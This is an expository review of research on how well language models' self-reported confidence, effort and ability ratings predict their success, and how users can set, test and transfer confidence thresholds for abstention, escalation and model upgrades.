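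| Controls | Standard: effort | Standard: ability | Standard: confidence | Hard: effort | Hard: ability | Hard: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response length | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Difficulty for people | 0.0201 | 0.0169 | 0.0184 | 0.0069 | 0.0127 | 0.0134 |
| Difficulty for language models | 0.0078 | 0.0075 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 | 0.0111 | 0.0108 |
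| Both difficulty ratings | 0.0075 | 0.0077 | 0.0098 | 0.0059 | 0.0092 | 0.0099 |

The models' self-reports did not depend on length alone. But length is a crude sign of difficulty, and its strongest correlation with effort was only 0.29.

The difficulty ratings made far more difference. With both included, effort added over 90% less than it did with the length controls, and confidence about 85% less. Effort also lost its lead over confidence, so its advantage in discrimination seems to come mostly from information about difficulty that another model can supply. On hard tasks, effort's contribution was statistically significant in only six of the twelve models. The researchers conclude that the self-reports largely keep their predictive value. This is true in the sense that most effects remain statistically significant, but they are very small.

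The test can't show where the shared information came from. Rating how hard a question is for a language model is close to predicting that these models will fail on it. If a model correctly indicates that a problem is beyond it and Claude Opus 4.7 also gives the problem a high difficulty rating, the model's own rating adds nothing new to the regression. The small remainder therefore shows that effort adds little for someone who already has a difficulty rating, not that models have no information about themselves. The remainder could also be too large, because a single model's imperfect ratings leave some real difficulty uncontrolled.

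### Lower effort ratings from larger models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reply that larger models report less effort on the same tasks. This is good evidence that different models rate the same task differently, but it doesn't show that the ratings contain information about particular answers.

Suppose a small model rates the effort of three tasks as 5, 7 and 9, and a large one rates them as 3, 5 and 7. The large model gives every task a lower rating, but the order is the same, so Kendall's W is 1. The large model may simply tend to rate work as easy in general. Such a shift could bring the average rating closer to the success rate, but it can't help a user tell which of a model's answers are right.

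### Information that only the model has

If a model has special information about its own correctness, its activations should predict its success better than another model's do. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Some classifiers used that model's activations after it had read the question, and others used the activations of a different model that had read the same question.

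On the full sets of questions, a model's own activations usually gave no advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so information about one model's success also predicted the other's. Among questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on mathematics.

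Ashuach and colleagues cite a similar result from *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), in which predictors trained on several models' past answers did about as well as those built for one model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's chance of success from its results on similar past tasks where it had stated similar confidence. Using another model's past results usually made calibration only slightly worse, but this failed where the models' errors differed. Models therefore seem to have only a little private information about whether they can recall a fact, and a written self-report may use even less of it than a classifier with access to the activations.

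### What models learn when trained to predict their accuracy

Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own success was often poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) offers an explanation. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. Each prediction was a number calculated from the model's activations before it answered. The study therefore shows what information training can extract from those activations, but ordinary written reports may not use the same information.

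The researchers recorded the probability that the original model gave to each option and calculated two quantities for every question:

accuracy = probability of the correct option

consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of their probabilities, which is highest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option.

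Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option it favours, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confident errors can therefore show whether a prediction follows accuracy or consistency.

The models were trained to predict their accuracy, but their predictions followed it closely only in arithmetic. On medical topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On a type of arithmetic left out of training, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

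This is likely because the arithmetic test closely resembled the training questions. The test used easy multiplications, and the models had trained on harder multiplications and easy additions. On science and medicine questions, the arithmetic-trained models' predictions followed consistency instead.

They also compared the two errors on each individual question:

difference in error = |accuracy − prediction| − |consistency − prediction|

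A positive value means that the prediction was closer to consistency. If the model in the example above favours a wrong option and predicts 0.85, the difference is 0.84 − 0.03, or 0.81. Across all test questions, this difference tended to rise with distance from the training data, meaning how much a question's text differs in meaning from the 100 most similar training questions (a correlation of 0.49).

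The predictions began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learn how well they do on particular topics, much as an outside observer could from their past results. A trained model can therefore look well calibrated on questions like those in its training data but be unable to detect its errors on other questions.

A predictor attached to the final layer might just copy the consistency of the option probabilities, because that layer produces them. To check this, the researchers retrained the models with the predictor attached halfway through the network. The predictions still followed consistency on science and medicine, but on arithmetic they no longer followed accuracy much more closely than consistency.

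### Errors that a model repeats

A model learns both true and false statements from its training text, and either can lead it to put nearly all its probability on one answer. It is equally consistent in both cases, so its consistency can't show whether the answer is correct. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B often predicted high accuracy when it gave the correct option a probability near zero. It never predicted less than 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although its actual accuracy on many questions was lower.

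If a model's self-reports follow the consistency of its answers, they can become miscalibrated on a new subject. Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions very consistently and gets 90 right, so its reports of 90% are calibrated. On 100 unfamiliar questions, it is just as consistent but gets only 60 right. Its reports stay at 90%, which is 30 points above its accuracy.

Larger models may not solve the problem. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that errors repeated across samples are at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones, while errors that vary between samples are much rarer. All four types of error-detection method it tested had serious trouble with the repeated errors.

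In an invented example, a small model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and a large model gets 15 wrong. Each model is consistent on 10 of its errors and on every question it gets right. A report that is high for consistent answers and low for the rest has an AUROC of 0.875 for the small model but only 0.67 for the large one. The large model is more accurate, but the report discriminates less well because most of the model's errors are as consistent as its correct answers.

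Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* that consistency also overlaps with difficulty. They gave models seven versions of each mathematics problem, including a Chinese translation, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers matched. On one problem that Qwen3-8B had originally solved, the model gave the right answer to two versions, the same wrong answer to three and no readable answer to the other two, so only four pairs matched.

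Models were less consistent on harder problems. Inconsistency correlated with difficulty, measured as the share of other models that failed, at 0.56 on one set of problems and 0.53 on the other. Among problems that the model itself got right, the correlations were still 0.55 and 0.42. Controlling for difficulty therefore also removes some information about consistency, and a high Kendall's W could partly reflect models being inconsistent on the same tasks.

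### Confidence and standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared models' stated confidence with a later choice. A model answered a question and stated its confidence, then saw its answer again and chose whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". On average across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher.

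That difference could arise even if confidence were only an estimate of correctness. If a model gives every answer above 70% confidence and withholds the rest, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers, even though some of the answers it gives are wrong. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. In four models without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice to answer (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

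For these models, stated confidence seems to add information about whether the model will stand by an answer, but not about whether the answer is right. The result is less clear for reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted their correctness better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons, possibly because the probability of the final answer doesn't reflect uncertainty in the reasoning before it.

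### The delegation game

A model's choices can also show what information it has, without any self-report. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed a game in which a model either answers a question itself or hands it to a teammate, aiming for as many right answers as possible between them. Before playing, the model sees the teammate's results on earlier questions, so it can estimate how good the teammate is. Ackerman also tested each model separately on all the questions to find out which ones it could answer alone.

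If a model and its teammate each get 60 of 100 questions right, delegating at random still gives a team score of about 60. If the model delegated exactly the 40 questions it would miss, and the teammate got 60% of those right, the team would score 84. The choice of questions to delegate therefore shows how well the model can tell which ones it is likely to get right.

The difficulty problem also arises in the game, since a model could delegate the questions that would look hard to anyone. Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, question length and human difficulty ratings. Where token probabilities were available, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

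With these controls, many models still tended to delegate the questions they had missed, but the partial correlation between correctness and the choice to answer was never above 0.3. On multiple-choice questions, the entropy of a model's answer probabilities predicted its choices better than correctness did, with partial correlations of up to nearly 0.5. This entropy is the H in the consistency formula, so the choices, like the predictions in Yax and colleagues' study, seem to follow consistency more closely than correctness.

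Signs of difficulty were often as influential as either factor, and sometimes misleading. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. For example, several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them.

Models also differed in how readily they delegated, regardless of what information they had. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash too rarely. The pattern was similar when the model had no teammate and could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate doesn't seem to be the cause. A model that answers too many questions overall can still choose better than chance which ones to delegate.

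Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better of the two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025. The newer ones generally made better use of information about their own performance, so current models may do better.

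## What calibration and stability mean for deployment decisions

Whether to let a model attempt a task depends on its chance of success and on what success and failure are worth. If the model overestimates that chance, a task can look worth attempting when it isn't. If the size of the overestimate varies between models, a confidence threshold that worked for one can produce a net loss with another.

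### The rule for acting

Suppose success brings a gain G, failure brings a loss L, and declining the task brings nothing. If the true chance of success is p, then

expected value of acting = p × G − (1 − p) × L = (G + L) × (p − L / (G + L))

This is positive when p is greater than L / (G + L). For a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the threshold is 0.75. From the second form of the equation, the expected loss here is 0.04 per task for each percentage point that the true chance of success is below the threshold. If every attempt also has a fixed loss c, whether or not it succeeds, the threshold rises to (L + c) / (G + L).

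*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models. The test would include an instruction to answer only if confidence is above t, and the model would lose t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For t = 0.75 the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the paper lists 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.67.

The rule depends on the true chance of being right, but a model supplies only its stated confidence. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, one group of answers had an average confidence of 0.95 but was right only 72.2% of the time. If a right answer gains 1 and a wrong answer loses 3, these answers appear to gain 0.80 each on average but actually lose about 0.11. The paper points out that this kind of failure is silent because the software keeps running and only the number of wrong answers rises.

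### The same report from two models

On the TBLite terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its chance of success by 13 percentage points on average and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. If these gaps applied evenly to every report, a reported 0.88 would correspond to a true chance of 0.75 for GLM-5.2 and 0.50 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each success gains 1 and each failure loses 3, attempting tasks with that reported chance would break even for GLM-5.2 and lose an average of 1 per task for Qwen3.5-9B (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1).

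The table shows the lowest stated probability at which each model should act, for a gain of 1 and several possible losses.

| Loss from failure | True chance needed | Cut-off for GLM-5.2 | Cut-off for Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | none (1.13) |
| 9 | 0.90 | none (1.03) | none (1.28) |

If a failure means a loss of 3, no reported chance of success from Qwen3.5-9B would justify acting. Even when the model reported 100%, its true chance of success would be 62%, and acting would lose an average of 0.52 per task.

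Real gaps vary from task to task. Subtracting a constant 38 points from Qwen3.5-9B's stated 18% on mlflow-register would give a negative probability. The constant-gap example shows how much a difference between models can matter, but a user would need tasks with known results to find the real cut-offs.

### Cheaper models, upgrades and escalation

If the cheaper Qwen3.5-9B replaced GLM-5.2 and the cut-off stayed at 0.88, each task at the cut-off would go from breaking even to losing 1. The swap would be worthwhile only if it saved more than 1 per task.

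*Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026), a study of compressed models, counts how many accept-or-decline decisions change when the compressed model replaces the original under the same threshold. This check needs no labels. Many changes are a warning, but the compressed model can still be unsafe when there are few. On token-auth-websocket, the self-reported chance of success was 88% for both terminal models, so the decision would have stayed the same even though the success rate fell from 81% to zero.

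An upgrade can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the loss is 1 and a user has set a cut-off of 0.88 for Qwen3.5-9B. After a switch to GLM-5.2, the old cut-off rejects tasks with a stated probability between 0.63 and 0.88, which would be worth up to 0.50 each. This error is harder to notice because it produces missed gains instead of failures.

A new model version can also fail questions that the old one answered correctly, even when its average accuracy is higher. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and one between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found such failures. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned worked better on harder mathematics and code. Users who depend on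 particular tasks should therefore retest them after an upgrade.

Many systems give each task to a small model first and pass it to a large one if the small model's confidence is low. If the large model costs c more per task, passing a task on beats letting the small model act when

(G + L) × (large model's true chance − small model's true chance) > c

The choice between the small and large models depends on the difference between their chances of success, so an overestimate cancels out only if it is the same for both. If both reported chances are 0.88, there is no reason, based on the reports alone, to pay for the large model. But under the assumed gaps between reported and actual chances, an attempt by the large model is worth 0.50 more than one by the small model when success gains 1 and failure loses 1.

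Self-reports that track how hard tasks are in general are a poor guide to which tasks to pass to a larger model. Suppose a small model fails 40 of 100 tasks and a large model can solve 20 of those 40. If the small model reports its lowest chances of success on the 20 tasks that neither can solve, passing those on adds cost but no successes. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that the benefit over passing tasks on at random depends on how well the score separates the current model's right answers from its wrong ones, compared with how well it does so for later models. Across five benchmarks, the best two-model systems were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

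The savings can be large when a user tunes the confidence threshold on known results. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models scored educational assessments and passed low-confidence decisions to a large model from the same family. For each family, the researchers tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. They chose the cheapest one that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's. Costs fell by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini.

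Letting the small model try again is an alternative to escalation, but only if there is a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B solved 85% of TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts. When it had to pick the best of its own attempts, its choice was right only 54% of the time. A random pick was right 42% of the time, and a single attempt by GLM-5.2 was right 73% of the time. Retries are therefore most useful where an outside test, such as a program's test suite, can check each attempt.

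### The work-contract experiment

A model could also apply the decision rule itself. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models contracts to write Python functions. Each of 512 trials consisted of nine consecutive offers. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned one dollar if its program passed every test and lost one dollar otherwise. Earlier offers, programs and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

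Half of the tasks were solvable, and the 512 trials covered every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted everything, or declined everything, would make no profit on average. A model that chose perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 per trial.

Since the gain and loss were equal, a model trying to maximize its average profit should accept whenever its true chance of success is above 50%. The researchers grouped the offers by the profit a model had made so far and, for each group, found the stated probability that best separated acceptances from refusals. These cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also implied that every model was risk-averse, meaning it required more than a 50% chance of success to accept.

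The models' decisions were therefore consistent with their stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high, so the models accepted too many contracts that they went on to fail. Risk aversion partly offset this. For example, a model that overestimates its chance of success by 20 percentage points but accepts a contract only when its stated probability is above 70% makes the same choices as a calibrated model with a cut-off of 50%.

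This is weaker evidence that the stated probability drives the decision, because the models wrote both in the same short reply. The probability came first, so they may have chosen a decision to match it.

Some models learned to decline more offers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose, although its average stated probability fell only a little. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than at the first, but every model was still overconfident at the end.

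Most of the added profit came from accepting fewer contracts, not from telling solvable tasks apart more accurately. The profit formula shows how this is possible:

average profit per offer = ½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model that accepts nearly everything earns almost nothing, however well its estimates rank the tasks, because it accepts nearly all of the unsolvable tasks too. If it keeps the same ranking but raises its cut-off, so that it accepts 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 20 cents per offer.

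The prompt told the models that past failures on accepted contracts were a sign of overconfidence and that they "should be more judicious in the future". Without that hint, the models might have learned less from those failures.

### The abstention test

Bhattacharyya and colleagues let six models abstain on their hard tasks. In one version, the model could simply decline. In others, it first rated its confidence, the effort it expected to need, its ability, or all three. The table shows selective accuracy, the percentage of attempted questions that a model answered correctly.

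| Model | No option to decline | Option only | Confidence first | Effort first | All three first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 38.5 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.2 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 39.4 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 27.7 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 29.4 | 29.3 |
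| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6 | 27.4 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 29.3 |

Claude's selective accuracy rose from 28.2% to 39.4% after it rated effort. Under the decision rule, answering every question breaks even if the loss from a wrong answer is 0.39 times the gain from a right one. Answering only the questions Claude chose breaks even at 0.65 times. Both are far below the example's loss of 3, at which Claude's chosen answers would lose about 1.42 each.

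Selective accuracy can rise because the model declines the questions it would get wrong within each kind of task, or because it declines more of the hardest kind. Claude did both. On AA-Omniscience, the set of hard factual questions, it declined 61%, and its accuracy rose from 21.7% to 50.3%. Declining at random would have left accuracy at about 22%, so Claude was declining questions it was more likely to get wrong.

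Asking Claude to rate effort made it decline 67% of the mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, up from 0.6% without any rating. Its accuracy on the questions it still answered was 3.1%, compared with 4.1% when it had to answer everything. With so few right answers, the drop could be chance, but there is no sign that Claude picked out the questions it could solve. Declining still raised its overall selective accuracy because it removed many questions that Claude nearly always got wrong.

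The paper also scores the decisions with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of its errors that it avoided. Claude's F1 was 0.49 after rating confidence and 0.59 after rating effort. But a model that is wrong 71.8% of the time would score 0.84 by declining every question, so a higher F1 here may reflect only more refusals.

In a separate comparison of the ratings themselves, the researchers ranked the questions by each rating, calculated accuracy on the best-rated 10%, 20% and so on, and summarised the results as the area under the accuracy curve. A larger area is better, and uninformative ratings would give roughly the model's overall accuracy.

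| Model | Confidence | Effort | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.509 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.503 |

Before the task, effort ratings ranked the questions less accurately than confidence ratings in four of the six models, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek. The advantage that effort ratings have after the task therefore doesn't reliably hold beforehand. Averaging all three ratings worked best in four models.

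Gemini's effort ratings were informative, but it rarely abstained. After rating effort, it declined 0.2% of the AA-Omniscience questions and got 43% of them wrong. A program that applied a cut-off to the ratings could have used information that Gemini did not use when deciding whether to answer.

### Putting the threshold in the prompt

Telling a model the threshold is simpler than applying one from outside, but small open models mostly fail to follow it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 0.75, with 1 point gained for a correct answer and 3 lost for a wrong one, all 12 would have lost 0.23 to 1.08 points per question, which is worse than declining every question.

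The wording of the reply options affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

Larger models may respond more. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that confidence predicts when models abstain, but that models give it too little weight relative to the threshold stated in the prompt. In the fitted decision rule, a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point increase in the threshold. With no threshold in the prompt, Gemma 27B tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be far too low if a wrong answer carried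 a loss of 3.

Training might close the gap. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a method for teaching models to adjust their decisions to a stated target without an outside rule. But the result of such training can be fragile. In Moon's attempt, one model answered 1% of questions at a threshold of 0.75, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt raised this to more than 93%.

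An outside threshold avoids this problem because a program makes the decision. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled answers to recalibrate the probability of "yes", and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. Coverage, the share of questions answered, fell as it should when the threshold rose, from 46% at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9.

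### When a constant offset is enough

Subtracting a constant from the model's stated probability is enough to correct it when the true success rate is lower by the same amount at every level where the user makes decisions. If that amount is also the same for the old and new models, the user can keep the old cut-off. If it differs, the user needs labelled tasks to measure it, but only the cut-off has to change.

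A user whose stakes never change needs only one cut-off for the model's reported chance of success. If higher reports always go with higher success rates, recalibration just moves that cut-off, and errors far from it don't affect the decision. A user whose stakes vary, or who compares two models' chances on each task, needs accurate probabilities across the whole range.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe three ways that scores can change when a new model version replaces an old one. They studied models that grade research proposals, not models that predict their own success, but the same distinctions apply:

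- The scores all move up or down and keep their order. Recalibration can fix this. Qwen 3.6 was mainly more lenient than Qwen 3.5.
- The order of the items changes. No correction to the old scores can restore it, so the new model has to score everything again. This happened from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4.
- The scores stop distinguishing between items. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Recalibration can't help, and Zhang and Yang advise against deploying such a model.

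A new model may succeed on different tasks than the old one, so it is not a fault in itself if its self-reports rank the tasks in a different order. The user should compare the new reports with the new model's results, not with the old reports.

### How far a threshold transfers

Even with the same model, a threshold can fail when the tasks or the prompt change. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on labelled school science questions. They chose the most lenient threshold at which the error rate among answered questions was below 10% with 95% confidence, using the Clopper-Pearson bound, an exact limit for proportions. Their scores came from token probabilities, so the effect sizes may differ for probabilities the model states.

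With a threshold set on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, Qwen3-4B exceeded the error limit in 47% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 32% when half the test questions were hard. Part of the Qwen3-4B result came from defining difficulty by the model's own score, but the figure was still 31% when difficulty was taken from another model. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level largely solved the problem.

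Changing the prompt caused a similar problem. Asking Qwen3-4B to reason step by step raised its error rate under the old threshold from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 67% under the old threshold. A more formal prompt made almost no difference, so a user can't tell in advance which changes matter.

Moon's results show that the direction of transfer between datasets also matters. At a threshold of 0.75, a correction fitted on TriviaQA's trivia questions and applied to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, did worse than declining every question. A correction fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still beat the abstention instruction at a threshold of 0.5.

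Each new setting therefore needs its own labels, though not thousands of them. Moon tested an outside threshold for OLMo 3 7B, with a gain of 1 for a right answer and a loss of 3 for a wrong one. Without recalibration, the threshold lost 0.887 per question. Fitting it on 100 labelled questions cut the loss to 0.042, and it gained 0.023 with 200 labels and 0.036 with 2,540. Salem and colleagues found a similar pattern when they set a threshold for Llama on a new set of questions. No threshold met their standard with 25 labels. With 50 labels, the model could answer 28% of the questions and still meet the standard, and this share rose to 56% with 100 labels, 68% with 250 and 70% with 500.

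### Checking a new model before reusing a threshold

The check should use recent tasks from the actual workload, in their usual mix, with the same prompt, harness, reasoning setting and grader as in deployment. It should include tasks that the old model declined, because accepted tasks alone can't show whether the new model could do more. It should exclude any tasks used to set the old cut-off.

The user can first check a new model without labels by counting how many decisions change and how many of its reports share the same value. Zhang and Yang treat more than half of the scores falling on one value as a collapse. Self-reports often cluster that much near the top of the scale, so this is a reason to look closely at AUROC but is not conclusive on its own.

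The main test measures the new model's success rate on the tasks it would accept under the old cut-off. If the required chance of success is 75%, the model must succeed on at least 83 of 100 accepted tasks before the user can be 95% confident that its true rate is above 75%. A model with a true rate of 85% would pass this test about three times in four. With 200 accepted tasks, it needs 161 successes, and the same model would pass about 97% of the time. If the cut-off accepts 40% of tasks, the user needs 250 tasks to get 100 accepted ones. If the tasks are related, the user needs more of them.

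The overall success rate can hide a problem near the cut-off. If 80 accepted tasks succeed 95% of the time and the 20 with the lowest reports succeed 50% of the time, the overall rate is 86%. But if each success gains 1 and each failure loses 3, those 20 tasks lose an average of 1 each. The user should therefore also check the success rate for tasks with reports just above the cut-off, and for each difficulty level separately.

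The test for a stable gap compares both models on the same tasks and needs a limit on how much the gap may change. This limit is the loss per task that the user can accept, divided by G + L. If G is 1, L is 3 and the user can accept a loss of 0.20 per task, the gap may change by 5 points in either direction. Testing against that limit took at least 550 tasks in the earlier example. Moon got a useful threshold from 200 labels, so setting a new threshold will often take fewer labels than showing that the old one still fits.

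The table lists the results that should block reuse of a threshold of 0.75, and what to do instead.

| Result for the new model | Action |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 83 of 100 accepted tasks succeed | Block the old cut-off, recalibrate on separate tasks and repeat the test |
| Tasks just above the cut-off succeed less than 75% of the time | Raise the cut-off and test it on new tasks |
| One difficulty level falls below 75% | Set a separate cut-off for that level, or decline those tasks |
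| The interval for the change in gap extends beyond the tolerance | Don't carry over the old correction; fit one for the new model |
| The interval for AUROC includes 0.5 | Don't select tasks by these reports unless a larger sample shows that they discriminate |

If tasks just below the cut-off succeed more than 75% of the time, reusing the cut-off is safe but needlessly excludes those tasks. The user can lower the cut-off after testing the lower value on new tasks.

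A small audit can miss a large change in how a judge scores proposals. In Zhang and Yang's audit of 48 proposals, GPT-5.4 and its replacement as judge, GPT-5.5, disagreed on whether 12.5% of the proposals met the acceptance threshold. On the larger set, they disagreed on 33%, which recalibration reduced to 19%. An audit of 48 proposals can reveal a collapse in the scores, but users setting a threshold should plan for the larger samples described above.
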